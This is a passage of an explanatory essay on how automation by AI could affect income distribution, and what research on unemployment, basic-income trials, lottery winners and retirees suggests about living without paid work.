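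Trammell prefers a progressive tax on capital itself. He agrees that a flat consumption tax would be more efficient, but under it the families that save most would still end up owning nearly everything. He accepts slower growth in order to spread ownership and the power that comes with it. Someone who cares only that everybody has a good income has less reason to accept slower growth.

The economists also disagree about taxing AI output, for example by the token, the small unit of text that companies charge for. Korinek and Lockwood consider this a reasonable form of consumption tax if it applies only to consumers. Growiec and colleagues expect such a tax to become useless, because software will be abundant and the income will go to scarce hardware. That objection depends on their assumption that software companies can't keep prices high for long.

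#### Capital that can move

Owners can avoid a national tax on capital by investing elsewhere. Trammell gives the example of an investor with equal amounts of capital in two countries. When one raises its tax, she puts all new investment into the other. If returns are 5% a year, the low-tax country will have twice as much of her capital as the other after around a decade. If returns are 100%, it takes one year. Full automation would also let her build in places with no skilled workers. A global tax would prevent this avoidance, but countries would have to agree on it, and each would gain by undercutting the others.

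On the other hand, Trammell thinks redistribution could become easier in one respect, because governments would no longer need to hold taxes down to encourage people to work hard.

Buying shares early avoids part of the problem. Korinek and Lockwood suggest that governments build up public investment funds before AI transforms the economy, and that AI companies promise in advance to share exceptional profits. If AI stalls, the fund earns ordinary returns. In the example, a fund that owned 10% of all compute would pay £3,000 per person when compute equals the human total, and £3 million after a 1,000-fold increase. These figures don't deduct what the fund would have to reinvest to keep its 10%. Autor and Kausik point out that Norway has done something similar with its oil revenue.

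A national fund pays only that nation's citizens. Poor countries have grown faster than rich ones in recent decades largely by combining imported equipment with their own cheap labour. Trammell expects full automation to remove that advantage, leaving each country's income roughly in proportion to the capital it starts with. Imas likewise limits his optimism about human work to rich countries, where customers could afford to pay for it. A country with few shares in AI companies and no data centres would have little to tax or distribute, so its people would depend on transfers from abroad, which no government has promised.

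## What people lose when they lose paid work

A basic income or a share in the machines could replace a displaced worker's pay. She might still miss other things her job gave her, such as colleagues who relied on her or a reason to get up at a fixed time. It is hard to tell how much those things matter on their own, because most people who lose a job lose their pay at the same time.

### Marienthal

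The best-known study of unemployment began when Paul Lazarsfeld, a young social researcher in Vienna, planned to study how workers spent their free time. According to Migrant Knowledge's *Drifting Along* (2020), Otto Bauer, the leader of Austria's Social Democrats, thought this was "pretty stupid" at a time of mass unemployment. Lazarsfeld instead studied Marienthal, a village near Vienna whose textile works had closed between July 1929 and February 1930.

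Marienthal had 1,486 inhabitants in 478 households, and only 93 households still had anyone in work, according to *Marienthal* (Jeřábek, 1997), a later article about the study. Three-quarters of the families lived on unemployment relief alone. Household incomes averaged about a quarter of normal wages.

Lazarsfeld's team worked in the village from December 1931 to May 1932. They kept a file on every household, took down 62 life histories and asked 80 people to record how they spent a day. They also collected family menus, shop sales and schoolchildren's essays about what they wanted for Christmas. To get to know people, they handed out donated clothes, ran sewing classes and offered free medical advice.

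Before the closure, the villagers had been keen readers, dancers, actors and political campaigners. *Marienthal*, the book on the study by Jahoda, Lazarsfeld and Zeisel, shows that they did less of almost all these activities once they had far more free time.

| Activity | Change |
|---|---|
| Library loans, 1929–31 | −49% |
| Subscriptions to the Social Democrats' political newspaper, 1927–30 | −60% |
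| Subscriptions to a lighter paper with the same politics, 1927–30 | −27% |
| Social Democratic Party membership, 1927–31 | −33% |
| Athletic club membership, 1927–31 | −52% |
| Workers' cycling club membership, 1927–31 | no change |
| Cremation society membership, 1927–31 | +19% |

Cost explains little of the decline. The library had stopped charging for loans, the political newspaper offered the unemployed a very cheap rate, and the clubs had cut their fees to almost nothing. The last two organisations in the table kept their members because they saved people money. The cycling club helped with compulsory insurance, and the cremation society protected families from a sudden funeral bill.

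Relations between neighbours got worse too. Anonymous letters accusing someone of working while drawing relief rose from 9 in 1928–29 to 28 in 1930–31, and 21 of the 28 accusations were false.

The men lost track of time. From a hidden spot at a window, the researchers watched 100 people walk along the main street. Of the 68 men, 46 stopped at least twice, compared with 5 of the 32 women. Out of another 100 men, 88 were not wearing a watch. One man recorded spending an hour walking home from the park, about 300 yards away, and for part of the morning he could write only "In the meantime midday comes around." Jahoda and colleagues called the men's leisure "a tragic gift". They thought that people use free time carefully when they have little of it, but that a man with the whole day free can put off any task and still not have done it by evening.

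The book describes the women, by contrast, as "merely unpaid, not really unemployed", because cooking, mending and budgeting on so little money filled the day. They kept their sense of time, but many still wanted to go back to the factory, even though working there had meant doing the housework late into the night. Several said this was not only about money. One 29-year-old said that alone within her own four walls she wasn't really alive. Since the women still had a full and regular day, they probably missed the company and the wider life of the factory.

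The researchers classed about 70% of families as "resigned", meaning they kept the household going but had no plans and expected nothing to change. Lazarsfeld was later embarrassed by the study, particularly its crude methods, unclear sampling and intuitive categories. The stopwatch timings and library records are harder to dismiss than those categories. But every family lost wages and work at the same time, so the study can't show which loss caused the harm.

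### Jahoda's explanation and Fryer's

Marie Jahoda, who wrote most of the Marienthal book, later turned its findings into a theory. She called pay the "manifest" benefit of a job because it is the reason people take one. Jobs also provide time structure, social contact, status, regular activity and shared purpose, which she called "latent" benefits because people don't take jobs to get them. For example, a mill that starts at seven gives its workers a regular time to get up. Jahoda argued that unemployed people become distressed mainly because they lose these latent benefits.

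The psychologist David Fryer blamed the harm of unemployment on the loss of pay. In his view, poverty takes away people's control over their lives. Someone who doesn't know whether she can pay next month's rent can't plan a holiday, a course or a move to another town, and she becomes passive because planning is pointless.

The Marienthal study supports both Fryer's emphasis on poverty and Jahoda's emphasis on the loss of work itself. Families with about 34 schillings a month, adjusted for household size, were still holding up, while those with 19 to 25 were mostly in despair or apathy. Library borrowing fell even though it had become free, which favours Jahoda, but one woman explained that she read less because "we have other problems these days".

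The two theories make different predictions about what happens when automation replaces people's work but still provides for them. Suppose one of the displaced translators receives her full salary for life. If Fryer is right, she should be fine, because she can pay her bills and make plans. If Jahoda is right, she has lost five things that the payment doesn't replace, and she will do well only if she finds them elsewhere.

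In *Work, Wellbeing, and Choice* (2026), a review of research on people without paid work, Chan, Bales and colleagues conclude that both theories are needed. They describe an Australian study by Creed and Macintyre that tested the two together on unemployed people. Financial strain was the strongest predictor of wellbeing. Status, time structure and shared purpose also predicted it, but social contact and regular activity did not. The study surveyed people only once, so some may have felt short of money because they were already depressed.

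European surveys also show that unemployed people don't necessarily see less of their friends and family, which is surprising given what the women of Marienthal said. They do drop out of clubs and expensive outings, mostly because they are poor. But they tend to mix with other unemployed people, perhaps to avoid being judged.

### What job loss does to health and happiness

People in poor health are more likely to lose their jobs, so a simple comparison of employed and unemployed people exaggerates how much unemployment harms health. To avoid this problem, researchers study plant closures, in which healthy and unhealthy workers lose their jobs together.

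A Danish study of plant closures found that workers' risk of dying was 79% higher in the year they lost their jobs, and still 11% higher twenty years later. If 2 in every 1,000 such workers would normally die in a year, a 79% increase would raise that to about 3.6. The closures also increased suicides, as well as deaths and hospital stays from traffic accidents, alcohol-related disease and mental illness. Chan and colleagues note that Denmark has a generous welfare system, and they expect larger effects in countries with weaker ones. These findings suggest that partial income support doesn't prevent serious harm. The study doesn't show how people would fare with a full and permanent income, because the Danish workers still lost money and had to look for new jobs.

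Studies that follow people over time find that unemployment damages mental health and life satisfaction, and that the damage grows the longer people are out of work. Lost income doesn't fully explain the damage. Some people stay less satisfied even after they find another job, which researchers call scarring. A recent American study using newer methods challenged this finding, but a later German study using the same methods found effects lasting at least five years. Scarring may be worst for people who are unemployed when young, which is worrying if AI is one reason American firms now hire fewer 22- to 25-year-olds in occupations exposed to it.

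#### Good days and a worse life

Losing paid work can reduce life satisfaction much more than day-to-day mood. Some studies find that employed and unemployed people feel about equally good on average over a day, even though the unemployed are much less satisfied with their lives.

Unemployed people may enjoy their days as much as workers do, partly because many people don't enjoy working and the unemployed spend those hours on something they like more. Suppose a worker rates her eight working hours 5 out of 10 and her eight free hours 8, which gives an average of 6.5. An unemployed neighbour who rates all sixteen of his waking hours 6.5 has the same average, although he enjoys his free time less than she does. But when an interviewer asks him to rate his life as a whole, he compares it with the life he wanted and gives a low score.

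A population without work might therefore escape the "nervous breakdown" that Keynes feared and still feel that their lives had gone wrong.

#### Reaching retirement age

Chan and colleagues report that unemployed people's wellbeing can rise when they reach retirement age, even if their income and daily routine stay the same. For example, a man who becomes a pensioner at 65 after three years out of work may have no more money or colleagues than he had the week before, but nobody now expects him to have a job.

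Neither lost pay nor lost routine can explain that improvement. The most likely explanation is the social norm that adults of working age should earn their living, which makes unemployment shameful and retirement respectable. This partly supports Jahoda, since status was one of the five benefits of work she listed. But it also means the status a job provides depends on how other people view those without one.

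The effect of automation may therefore depend on how many people it displaces. If machines replaced a tenth of workers, the rest would keep the norm that people should work, and those displaced would probably feel much as unemployed people do now. If machines replaced nearly everyone, the norm might fade, though perhaps not quickly, since 67% of respondents in a recent American poll said people need jobs to have purpose and dignity. Even widespread unemployment might still harm people. Most families in Marienthal were out of work and still suffered, but they were also poor and hoped for years that the factory would reopen.

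### Paid work compared with cash

An experiment can separate the effects of pay from those of work by giving some people a job and others the same money without one. Reshmaan Hussam and colleagues did this with 745 Rohingya refugees in Bangladesh, and reported the results in *The Psychosocial Value of Employment* (2022). One group received weekly cash, another received paid work of equal value, and a third was a control group.

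In one study, work improved participants' psychological wellbeing substantially more than cash alone. Afterwards, 66% of those who had worked were willing to continue for a while without pay. The participants were very poor, so if lost income were the only problem with being out of work, the cash should have helped about as much as the job.

Fryer's supporters can reasonably reply that a few weeks of cash don't let a refugee plan her future, and that neither payment nor work got her out of the camp. The experiment therefore tests the effect of extra money, not of lasting financial security. Refugees in the camps also have few permitted jobs and little else to do, so a job probably adds more to their days than it would for someone with many other ways to spend their time.

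Still, the experiment is the cleanest evidence that work can benefit people in ways an equal payment doesn't. Jahoda had reached a similar view by late 1933, when she went back to Marienthal and found the new authoritarian government putting unemployed people to work. She opposed almost everything that government did, but she supported the scheme because she thought only work of some kind could counter the villagers' resignation. Lazarsfeld later summed up the study's lesson as "the dole is wrong", meaning that governments should create jobs for the unemployed instead of only paying them. O'Neill and colleagues, who worry that a basic income could leave a "meaning vacuum", similarly propose using some of the gains from AI to pay for jobs in areas such as mental health support and environmental restoration.

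### What people say they would give up their jobs for

People who still have jobs can say how much money they would want to give them up. *What is Work For?* (Jacobs, 2026) surveyed 8,234 working-age adults in Britain, the United States, Denmark and India in June and July 2026. Julian Jacobs works at the University of Oxford and Google DeepMind, which funded the survey. Of the respondents, 81% said they were satisfied with their jobs.

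Jacobs asked workers to imagine being offered a guaranteed income to quit, with their pension, health cover and paid leave unchanged. The first offer was 60% of their current salary, and it rose in steps of 10 points to 120%. A slight majority had accepted by the time the offer reached 80%, and about three-quarters had by 100%. One in five refused even 120%. Low and high earners refused at similar rates, 21% and 22%. The refusal rate was highest in India, at 29%, but the Indian sample was online and 77% of it had degrees, so it doesn't represent the country's workers.

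Jacobs describes the choice with a formula. The income that would just persuade someone to quit is

T* = M + (N_W − N_NW)/α

Here M is her salary, N_W is the value of everything else the job gives her, N_NW is the value of what she would have without it, and α converts these values into money. A translator at the translation bureau earns £60,000 a year. If she values her work and colleagues at £6,000 a year more than the life she would have without them, she needs £66,000 a year to leave. If she would leave for £48,000, she values life without the job at £12,000 a year more than everything the job gives her besides pay.

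The median worker in the survey would have left their job in exchange for 80% of their salary. By this measure, the typical worker values freedom from the job more than the companionship, purpose and status it provides. This fits poorly with the idea that work is the main source of meaning in most people's lives. However, people who stop working also save money on things like commuting, which could account for part of the 20% of salary they would give up.

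#### Why people value their jobs

The survey also asked how much pay, purpose, the company of others and recognition mattered to people in their work. Jacobs used the answers to sort 6,224 workers into four groups, and asked what they would do if they lost their jobs and received a basic income. They could choose more than one activity.

| What the worker values most | Share of workers | Would refuse even 120% of salary | Would do paid work or start a business | Would volunteer or care for others |
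|---|---|---|---|---|
| The work itself (purpose, learning, contribution) | 33% | 23% | 46% | 57% |
| Pay and benefits | 26% | 14% | 39% | 46% |
| Company and belonging | 23% | 17% | 46% | 51% |
| Status and recognition | 17% | 17% | 55% | 45% |

The proportions of the four groups were about the same among rich and poor, and in office and manual jobs. Motivation by the work itself is therefore not limited to professionals, and was as common among craft workers (33%) as in the whole sample.

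The estimate that 26% of workers are motivated mainly by pay is probably too low. About a third of the workers gave two or three motives the same top score. Jacobs broke these ties in favour of whichever motive fewer workers rated that highly, which often moved people who cared equally about pay and purpose out of the pay group. A nurse who called both pay and purpose "very important" would probably count as motivated by the work itself.

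The groups also differed less than their names suggest. Workers motivated by the work itself wanted more money to quit than those motivated by pay, but the difference was about 2 to 6 percent of their salary, depending on how Jacobs counted the people who refused every offer. On a $60,000 salary, that is about $1,100 to $3,500 a year.

#### Why the answers may mislead

The people surveyed did not have to act on their answers, and Jacobs suggests that people may exaggerate their attachment to their jobs when nothing is at stake. They may also underestimate it, because Jahoda's latent benefits are by-products of work that people may not notice until they are gone. A worker imagining her life without a job might picture the free time but not consider how she would fill it. Most lottery winners, who face something closer to the real choice, keep working.

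Many of the 75% who would leave their jobs for a guaranteed income want a different job more than no job. Between 39% and 55% of each group said they would do paid work or start a business. People motivated by status may have asked for the least money to leave partly because they see a guaranteed income as a chance to move up.

Among people who accepted an offer, workers aged 18 to 29 asked for the least, 73% of their salary on average, compared with 78% among those over 55. If some people refused because a guarantee based on their current salary would leave out future pay rises, young workers should have asked for the most, since they have most of their promotions ahead of them.

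The biggest difference from automation is that these workers could say no, so anyone who accepted the offer had judged that they would be better off. The offer also went to one person at a time, while friends and neighbours still had jobs. The survey is good evidence that many people would welcome more freedom from their present jobs, but it can't show how they would feel if nobody wanted their work.

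### Meaning in the jobs that remain

AI may change what people get from work long before it takes their jobs. O'Neill and colleagues found that many of the jobs AI could affect are ones that people find satisfying and meaningful. Workers seem to be aware of this. In Jacobs's survey, 40% of office and professional workers thought AI was at least somewhat likely to replace them within ten years, compared with 29% of manual and service workers.

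Most jobs contain both meaningful and pointless tasks, so the effect on workers depends on which ones AI takes. For *Will AI Agents Free Us From Meaningless Work?* (2026), Ghia, Ranjit and colleagues asked 202 American workers to rate 171 computer-based tasks from their own occupations. The workers rated how pointless each task felt using five statements, such as "If I stopped doing this task, nothing important would change". One nurse rated ordering and interpreting diagnostic tests as highly purposeful, but recording patients' details as less so. Overall, routine and administrative tasks, such as processing loan applications, tended to feel the most pointless, and tasks involving decisions or other people the least.

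Workers mostly wanted AI to take over pointless tasks. When a task was rated one standard deviation more pointless, their desire to hand it over rose by 0.39 points on a five-point scale. They also thought these tasks needed less human involvement. A nurse would probably like her job more if software took over the record-keeping and left her the diagnoses.

But employers choose what to automate, mostly based on cost. Ghia and colleagues cite a study by Ranjit and others, which found that the tasks most exposed to AI are often creative ones that people enjoy and that give them some control. A designer might spend less time drawing but still have to prepare invoices. Even when AI takes over routine work, it can leave people with unpleasant tasks, such as dealing with the angry customers whom Alibaba's software passed to human staff.

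Researchers have studied workers' satisfaction much less than their productivity. In Noy and Zhang's writing experiment, professionals who used ChatGPT reported higher job satisfaction, but they did only short tasks, so the gain may reflect novelty or the relief of finishing early. In a 2026 survey by Jacobs, 81% said they were satisfied, which suggests that AI has not yet made most people unhappy at work. However, the survey has no earlier round for comparison and does not show whether heavy AI users are more or less satisfied than others.

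In the survey, workers who thought AI was more likely to replace them would have quit for less money. For each standard deviation increase in perceived threat, the income they wanted in order to quit fell by about 2 percentage points of salary among those motivated by pay, and by 3 to 4 points among those motivated by the work itself or the company of other people. They may already feel that the job matters less, or they may prefer a guaranteed income to a salary that might disappear. Jacobs also points out that pessimistic people might both expect replacement and settle for less, in which case AI has not changed their attachment to their jobs.

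## How people live when they have income and no need to work

Lottery winners, pensioners and the spouses of high earners actually have the income without a job that the workers in Jacobs's survey only imagined. Keynes judged from his impressions of the rich that such people mostly fail at leisure. Chan and colleagues at Google DeepMind reviewed studies of much larger numbers of them and found that people can live well without ordinary paid work, though many don't. Their review covers only the studies they judged most informative, so its broad patterns are more reliable than any single figure.

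### Lottery winners

Lottery winners get money by chance and can keep it whether or not they work. In several American and Swedish studies, 85% to 89% of winners kept working.

Many of these winners could not have afforded to stop working. The average prize in the Swedish study was just under $400,000 in 2026 money, which would provide about $16,000 a year at a 4% return. One American study is more informative because its average prize was $7.2 million. Those who kept working had won $5.2 million on average, enough for about $200,000 a year. If 85% to 89% of the winners kept working, those who stopped must have won around $20 million on average. Winners of bigger prizes therefore seem to have been more likely to stop, although a few huge jackpots could account for most of the difference.

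Winners were more likely to keep working if their job was a large part of their identity or was psychologically rewarding. Older winners were more likely to retire.

These results seem to conflict with Jacobs's survey, in which about three-quarters of workers said they would quit for an income no higher than their salary. But those workers would have had to quit to get the money, while lottery winners can keep their jobs as well as the prize. A translator earning £60,000 a year might happily quit if she could receive the same income without working, but keep her job if she were given £60,000 a year on top of her salary.

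Lottery winners mostly used the money to make their working lives more flexible. Many Swedish winners took unpaid leave for a few weeks at a time, and others cut their hours. Over a lifetime, winners give up wages equal to about 11% of their prize, or about $11,000 for a $100,000 prize. Keynes expected richer people to work less, and winners do, but they cut their hours far less than he predicted.

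Lottery players tend to earn more and take more risks than the people a public income scheme would mostly serve. Winners also stay in jobs where an employer still wants them, so their choices are weak evidence about people no employer would hire.

### A thousand dollars a month for three years

Guaranteed income trials can include people who don't play the lottery. In the largest detailed American trial, two nonprofit organisations chose 1,000 people at random to receive $1,000 a month for three years with no conditions, while 2,000 others received $50 a month. The participants were 21 to 40 years old and lived in Texas and Illinois. Their average household income was about $29,900 a year, so the $1,000 payments raised it by roughly 40%. Vivalt, Rhodes and colleagues reported the results in *The Employment Effects of a Guaranteed Income* (2024) and revised them in January 2026.

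The recipients worked about 1.3 hours a week less than the control group, and the share with a job was 4.1 percentage points lower. Their partners cut their hours by a similar amount. For every extra dollar received, households' other income fell by about 28 cents, so they spent most of the money, with the largest share going to everyday goods and services.

Most of the fall in hours came from people who left a job or took longer to find one. Unlike the Swedish lottery winners, few participants stayed in a job and cut their hours. Many low-paid jobs don't allow this, and 44% of the employed participants said at the start of the study that they wanted either more hours or fewer.

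#### How people used the freed time

To find out what people did instead of working, the researchers asked them to record whole days in 15-minute blocks in a phone app. Recipients spent most of the extra time on leisure, followed by travel other than commuting. They did not spend noticeably more time on childcare, exercise, job hunting, improving their skills, or being with friends or family. The only change in who they spent time with was less time "with my boss", and even that could be a chance result.

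The recipients became more interested in starting a business but were hardly any more likely to start one. Those who were working did not end up in better jobs, although the money might have let them wait for better offers.

CBPP, an American think tank, interprets the same data as showing more ambition among recipients. Its report *With Stronger Income Support, Young Adults Shifted Focus From Work to School* found that recipients in their twenties worked a little under two hours a week less and spent most of that time on education. It found no effect on employment among people aged 30 to 40. Vivalt and colleagues also found larger effects on education among younger recipients, but most of those estimates are indistinguishable from zero, especially after adjusting for the number of subgroups they examined.

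#### Wellbeing rose, then fell back

In the first year, recipients were more satisfied with their lives than the control group and had a better balance of good and bad feelings. By the second year, the advantage was smaller and no longer statistically clear. By the end, recipients scored slightly lower than the control group, though the difference could easily be due to chance. A one-year trial would have made the payments look much more beneficial.

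*Does Income Affect Health?* (Miller, Rhodes and colleagues, 2024) found the same pattern in the participants' health. Stress and food security improved a lot but only briefly, and mental health was no better after the first year, even though recipients used more hospital and dental care.

Vivalt and colleagues attribute the fading to people getting used to having more money. The end date may also have mattered, since payments that stop after three years are a poor basis for the long-term plans Fryer thought people need. Some studies of lottery winners, whose money is theirs for good, have found lasting gains in wellbeing. But lottery prizes also differ in size from these payments and go to different people, so the comparison can't show which explanation is right.

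Another trial found longer-lasting benefits. In *Improvements in stress and sleep following 24-months of Guaranteed Income* (2026), Black women in Georgia who received a guaranteed income reported less mental distress and better sleep than a comparison group after one year and again after two.

Trial results for employment also vary. *What Can We Learn from Guaranteed Basic Income Pilots* (2026), published by the American Enterprise Institute, reports that employment rose by an average of 0.8 percentage points across the 30 randomised American trials that measured and reported it. But only four of those trials gave money to at least 500 people. With 250 people in each group, chance could easily shift a trial's employment result by four or five percentage points, so the large trial in Texas and Illinois deserves more weight than most of the others.

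In that trial, $12,000 a year did not make people idle, but they still needed to work, so it is weak evidence about life without a job. Some recipients came to see work as more important, according to *New Research*, a web page where one of the trial's economists summarises related papers.

### Retirement

Retirees are the largest group of people who live without paid work, and more than 90% of American retirees say they are satisfied with their lives. Americans over 60 rate their lives at 7 or 8 out of 10, even though health and income usually decline at that age. Their ratings are about the same as the national average of 7.7 and above the 6.3 of college students.

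One study tracked people's wellbeing before and after they retired. Wellbeing stayed about the same for around 70% of them. For another 25% or so it dipped and then recovered, and for about 5%, often people leaving stressful or unhappy jobs, it improved steadily. The study found no group with a permanent decline. But it included only people who lived for at least eight years or so after retiring, and those who died sooner may have fared worse.

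#### People who did not choose to retire

Between 20% and 30% of retirees say they had to stop working, for reasons such as poor health, a layoff or a relative who needed care. Their physical and mental health is worse than that of people who retired by choice, even when researchers compare people with similar incomes, past health and past jobs. Mental health falls steeply after people are laid off or pressured by an employer to retire, but not after they retire to spend time with family or pursue an interest.

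Part of the difference may arise because people who are miserable in retirement are more inclined to remember it as forced. Statistical adjustments for health are also imperfect, and a person who leaves work because of a bad heart would probably have felt worse even without retiring.

#### Memory and purpose

Retirement can lower cognitive ability, an effect that satisfaction surveys don't measure. People with failing memories may retire early, so retirees could score worse on mental tests even if retirement did them no harm. Rohwedder and Willis addressed this problem by comparing countries whose pension policies lead people to retire at different ages, since a national policy doesn't depend on any one person's memory. They found that earlier retirement still led to lower cognitive ability. Researchers later found the same within the United States and Britain, and the decline seems to be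 worse for men than for women.

Retirees also report slightly less purpose in life on average, though the effect often reverses for people leaving physically hard jobs that gave them little control. A warehouse worker, for example, may find more purpose in his allotment than he did in loading lorries. If AI takes office jobs before manual ones, the people it displaces will be more likely to feel a loss of purpose.

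#### An hour or two of volunteering

Older people who volunteer tend to have better health, more satisfaction and a stronger sense of purpose. The benefits appear at about one hour a week, and volunteering for more than two hours adds little. Volunteers benefit more when they do a variety of things and feel appreciated. Healthy and sociable people are probably more likely to volunteer, which would exaggerate the effect.

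These studies suggest that much less work than Keynes's fifteen hours a week might be enough, at least for people who have already had a career and whose neighbours don't expect them to have a job.

Hobbies, especially physical ones, are linked to better mental health and slower decline. Looking after others has mixed effects. Grandparents who babysit now and then tend to have better mental health, but those who raise their grandchildren full-time are more stressed and less happy. In the United States and China, grandfathers find this harder than grandmothers do, perhaps because fewer men learned to care for children when they were younger. Caring for others therefore can't replace paid work for everyone.

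### Living on a spouse's income or the state's

Retirees usually draw on pensions that they earned or that the law guarantees. Other people depend on somebody who could stop providing for them.

#### Stay-at-home spouses

Mothers' wellbeing depends less on having a job than on whether their situation matches what they want. In one study, mothers who stayed at home but wanted a job coped worst, even compared with those who worked because they needed the money but would rather have been at home. The mothers at home had plenty to do and children who needed them, so being busy and useful did not make up for having no choice.

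Having their own income also makes it easier for people to leave a marriage. Women who earn money are more likely to end unhappy marriages, but no more likely to end happy ones. Men who depend entirely on their partner's income report more psychological discomfort than men who earn about as much as their partner.

Depending on a spouse's income can seem safe for decades and then leave a person much poorer. Women who divorce after 50 see their standard of living fall by 45% on average, compared with 21% for men, because many of them gave up years of earnings to raise children. If each spouse had a standard of living that would cost a single person £40,000 a year, these average falls would leave her with the equivalent of £22,000 and him with £31,600.

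#### Citizens of the Gulf states

The Gulf monarchies provided for their citizens mainly by giving them government jobs. In 2001, most of these states employed more than 60% of their national workforce in the public sector, and the United Arab Emirates employed 90%. The jobs were secure, with better pay and lighter work than in private firms. Across the Arab countries, public employees report being happier and more satisfied with their lives than private-sector employees. Many young people preferred to stay unemployed while they waited for a government job.

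The comparison is with private employees rather than people without jobs, so it can't separate the benefit of having a role from the benefit of good pay and short hours. But it shows that people can be content in jobs that exist mainly to support them, which could be somewhat encouraging for a government that wanted to provide jobs after automation.

After oil prices crashed in 2014, the Gulf states tried to move citizens into private firms. Many would accept only pay close to what the government had offered, and many lacked the skills private employers wanted. When people objected to cuts in subsidies on necessities, governments often restricted political activity and increased repression.

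Governments can create such jobs differently from the Gulf states. During the Great Depression, the United States put young unemployed men to work on conservation projects in the Civilian Conservation Corps. Men who spent more time in the Corps lived about a year longer and earned 4.6% more over their lifetimes, although their wages were no higher at first. A randomised experiment with a similar American programme in the 1990s, the Job Corps, had comparable results. Both programmes trained young people for an economy that needed workers, which may explain much of the benefit.

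#### What the two cases suggest about dependence

A wife who has been out of work for twenty years can still look for a job, and the Gulf states needed at least some of their citizens' skills. People living on a basic income after full automation would have neither source of leverage, so their votes would matter more. Chan and colleagues therefore count long-term control over one's circumstances as part of wellbeing, alongside the choice of whether to work. This is another argument for giving people shares in the machines as well as a yearly payment.

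### Courtiers and the struggle for status

For centuries, aristocrats lived on income from land and did not need jobs. If machines do all the necessary work, people may expect to spend their time on friends and family. Clara Collier argues in Asterisk that relationships would then matter much more, because people would have to rely on them for the respect they now get from work.

Collier's example is life at a royal court, where courtiers had every material comfort and spent their days in intrigue. She describes "almost no conversation that is not ultimately about jockeying for favor" with somebody closer to power. Most modern readers find this undignified because they associate dignity with diligent, productive work. Aristocrats got their dignity from honour and family rank, and had to defend it constantly.

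Paid work lets people win respect in a way that depends less on whom they know. A translator who does good work can earn a living even if she is shy, has few connections and is not much liked by the owner of the bureau that hires her. A person who depends on friends and patrons for respect can lose it by falling out with one of them. In *All Work and No Play*, her introduction to the same issue of the magazine, Collier praises paid employment for being "cold" and "impersonal".

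In Asterisk, Collier also draws on Susan Ostrander's *Women of the Upper Class*, a 1984 study of wealthy women in an unnamed Midwestern city, but adds that their world was not a pure example of life after work.

The court is a vivid but selective example. Courtiers competed because the monarch controlled the offices, land and titles they wanted. Pensioners also have an income without a job, but they don't usually plot against one another, because their peers can't raise or cut their pensions. The risk Collier describes is probably greatest if a few people own the machines and everyone else relies on their goodwill. A secure and equal income would remove much of the reason to flatter anyone, but people would still want to rank above their neighbours.

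### Choice, substitutes and other people's expectations

Chan and colleagues attribute the differences between these groups to three factors. The first is choice, meaning whether people chose to stop working and whether they keep control of their lives afterwards. The second is whether something else provides the latent benefits of work, such as time structure and shared purpose. The third is the society they live in, including how strongly it expects adults to work and how well the state protects those who don't.

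| Group | Did they choose to have no job? | How other people tend to see it | How they fare |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voluntary retirees | Yes | Earned | About as satisfied as before |
| Forced retirees | No | Earned | Worse physical and mental health |
| Unemployed people of working age | No | A failing | Much less satisfied with life |
| Unemployed people after reaching pension age | No | Earned | More satisfied than before |
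| Mothers at home who want a job | No | Acceptable | Worst adjusted of the mothers studied |

Forced and voluntary retirees have the same social standing, so the difference in how they fare is the best evidence that choice matters. Unemployed people who reach pension age gain social standing but no choice. In one European study, depression fell by 23% when people passed the age at which they could draw an early pension. Neither comparison tests substitutes for work. The evidence on substitutes comes mainly from volunteers and from the Rohingya camp, where paid work helped refugees more than the same amount of cash.

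#### Whether the stigma would fade

A review of 29 studies found that unemployment harms wellbeing more in countries where people feel more strongly that everyone should work. Men usually suffer more from unemployment than women do. A German study found that living with a partner made unemployment harder for men and easier for women, perhaps because many men still feel they should be the breadwinner.

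Expectations about work also vary within a country. In Britain, unemployment did less psychological harm to people whose partner was also out of work, or who lived in a region where many people of their own sex were. This supports the idea that the shame of unemployment would ease if AI displaced most workers.

But the same studies found that people who still had jobs were sometimes unhappier when more of those around them had none, possibly because they feared for their own jobs or felt stuck in them. In the Danish plant closures, job loss raised the risk of death by more where local unemployment was high. Unemployment seems to be less shameful when it is common, but that doesn't replace lost income or make it easier to find work.

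Government support makes a large difference to how people fare without work. After plant closures, depression rose almost four times as much among American workers as among European ones, and savings protected only the Americans. Attitudes to work also differ between the two places, but within the United States, unemployment harms health less and raises suicide risk less in states with more generous unemployment benefits.

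#### Is money enough?

Chan and colleagues conclude that a basic income would be valuable but far from enough, because it replaces pay without giving people purpose, standing or a say in what happens to them. They favour a range of options, including volunteering, civic roles and government jobs, so that people can choose what suits them.

The conclusion is plausible, but it does not draw on trials of basic income, which were left out mainly because most participants still need to work. The large American trial partly supports it. Recipients had more money and a little more free time, but after the first year they felt neither better nor clearly worse than the control group. Nothing in the trial suggests that a modest, temporary increase in leisure harms people.

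### How these groups differ from a population nobody needs

Each of these groups is a minority in a society where most adults work. The retired teacher's friends may still have jobs, and her standing rests partly on a shared belief that she has "paid her dues". If AI displaces only some workers, most adults will still work, and Chan and colleagues reasonably think the evidence applies best to that case. If it displaces nearly everyone, the stigma of unemployment might fade, but so might the status that retirees now enjoy, because people would not have had careers to retire from.

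Many of these people had also worked for decades. A career gives people skills, friends, stories and a sense of having contributed that they can draw on in retirement. None of the studies covers people who knew from childhood that they would never need a job. Young Gulf citizens come closest, but they were waiting for jobs they expected to get. A person displaced at 25 would also have to fill about sixty years, compared with about twenty for a retiree, and researchers have no way yet to measure what that does to memory or motivation.

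Chan and colleagues also point to people who save hard to retire in their thirties or forties, and to some low-income societies that have lived with very high unemployment for generations. Both groups might be informative, but neither would be a perfect match, since the early retirees chose to stop working and the people in poor societies lack a secure income.

The biggest difference is that most of the people in these studies could still be useful to somebody. The lottery winner could go back to her job, the mother at home was bringing up children, and the volunteer was doing something that nobody else would have done. Suppose a retired accountant spends two hours a week on a charity's books. He feels appreciated because the charity can't afford to pay anyone else. If software kept the books perfectly for free, the charity might still let him do them, but he would know it was doing him a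 favour. He could visit lonely people instead, but they would need him only if they preferred his company to a machine's.

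## Whether a life needs useful work to have meaning

The retired accountant whose charity no longer needs him still has his income, his friends and his health. A pessimist would say that he has lost something a fulfilling life can't do without. The argument runs like this:

1. A fulfilling life requires contributing something to other people or achieving something difficult.
2. If AI does everything better and more cheaply than people, human effort contributes nothing.
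3. If AI does everything better and more cheaply than people, human effort achieves nothing.
4. So once AI does everything better and more cheaply, nobody can live a fulfilling life.

The conclusion follows from the premises, so anyone who rejects it has to reject a premise. The conclusion is about the worth of a life, not how the life feels. Even if the accountant were cheerful every day and rated his life 9 out of 10, the pessimist would still think he was missing something.

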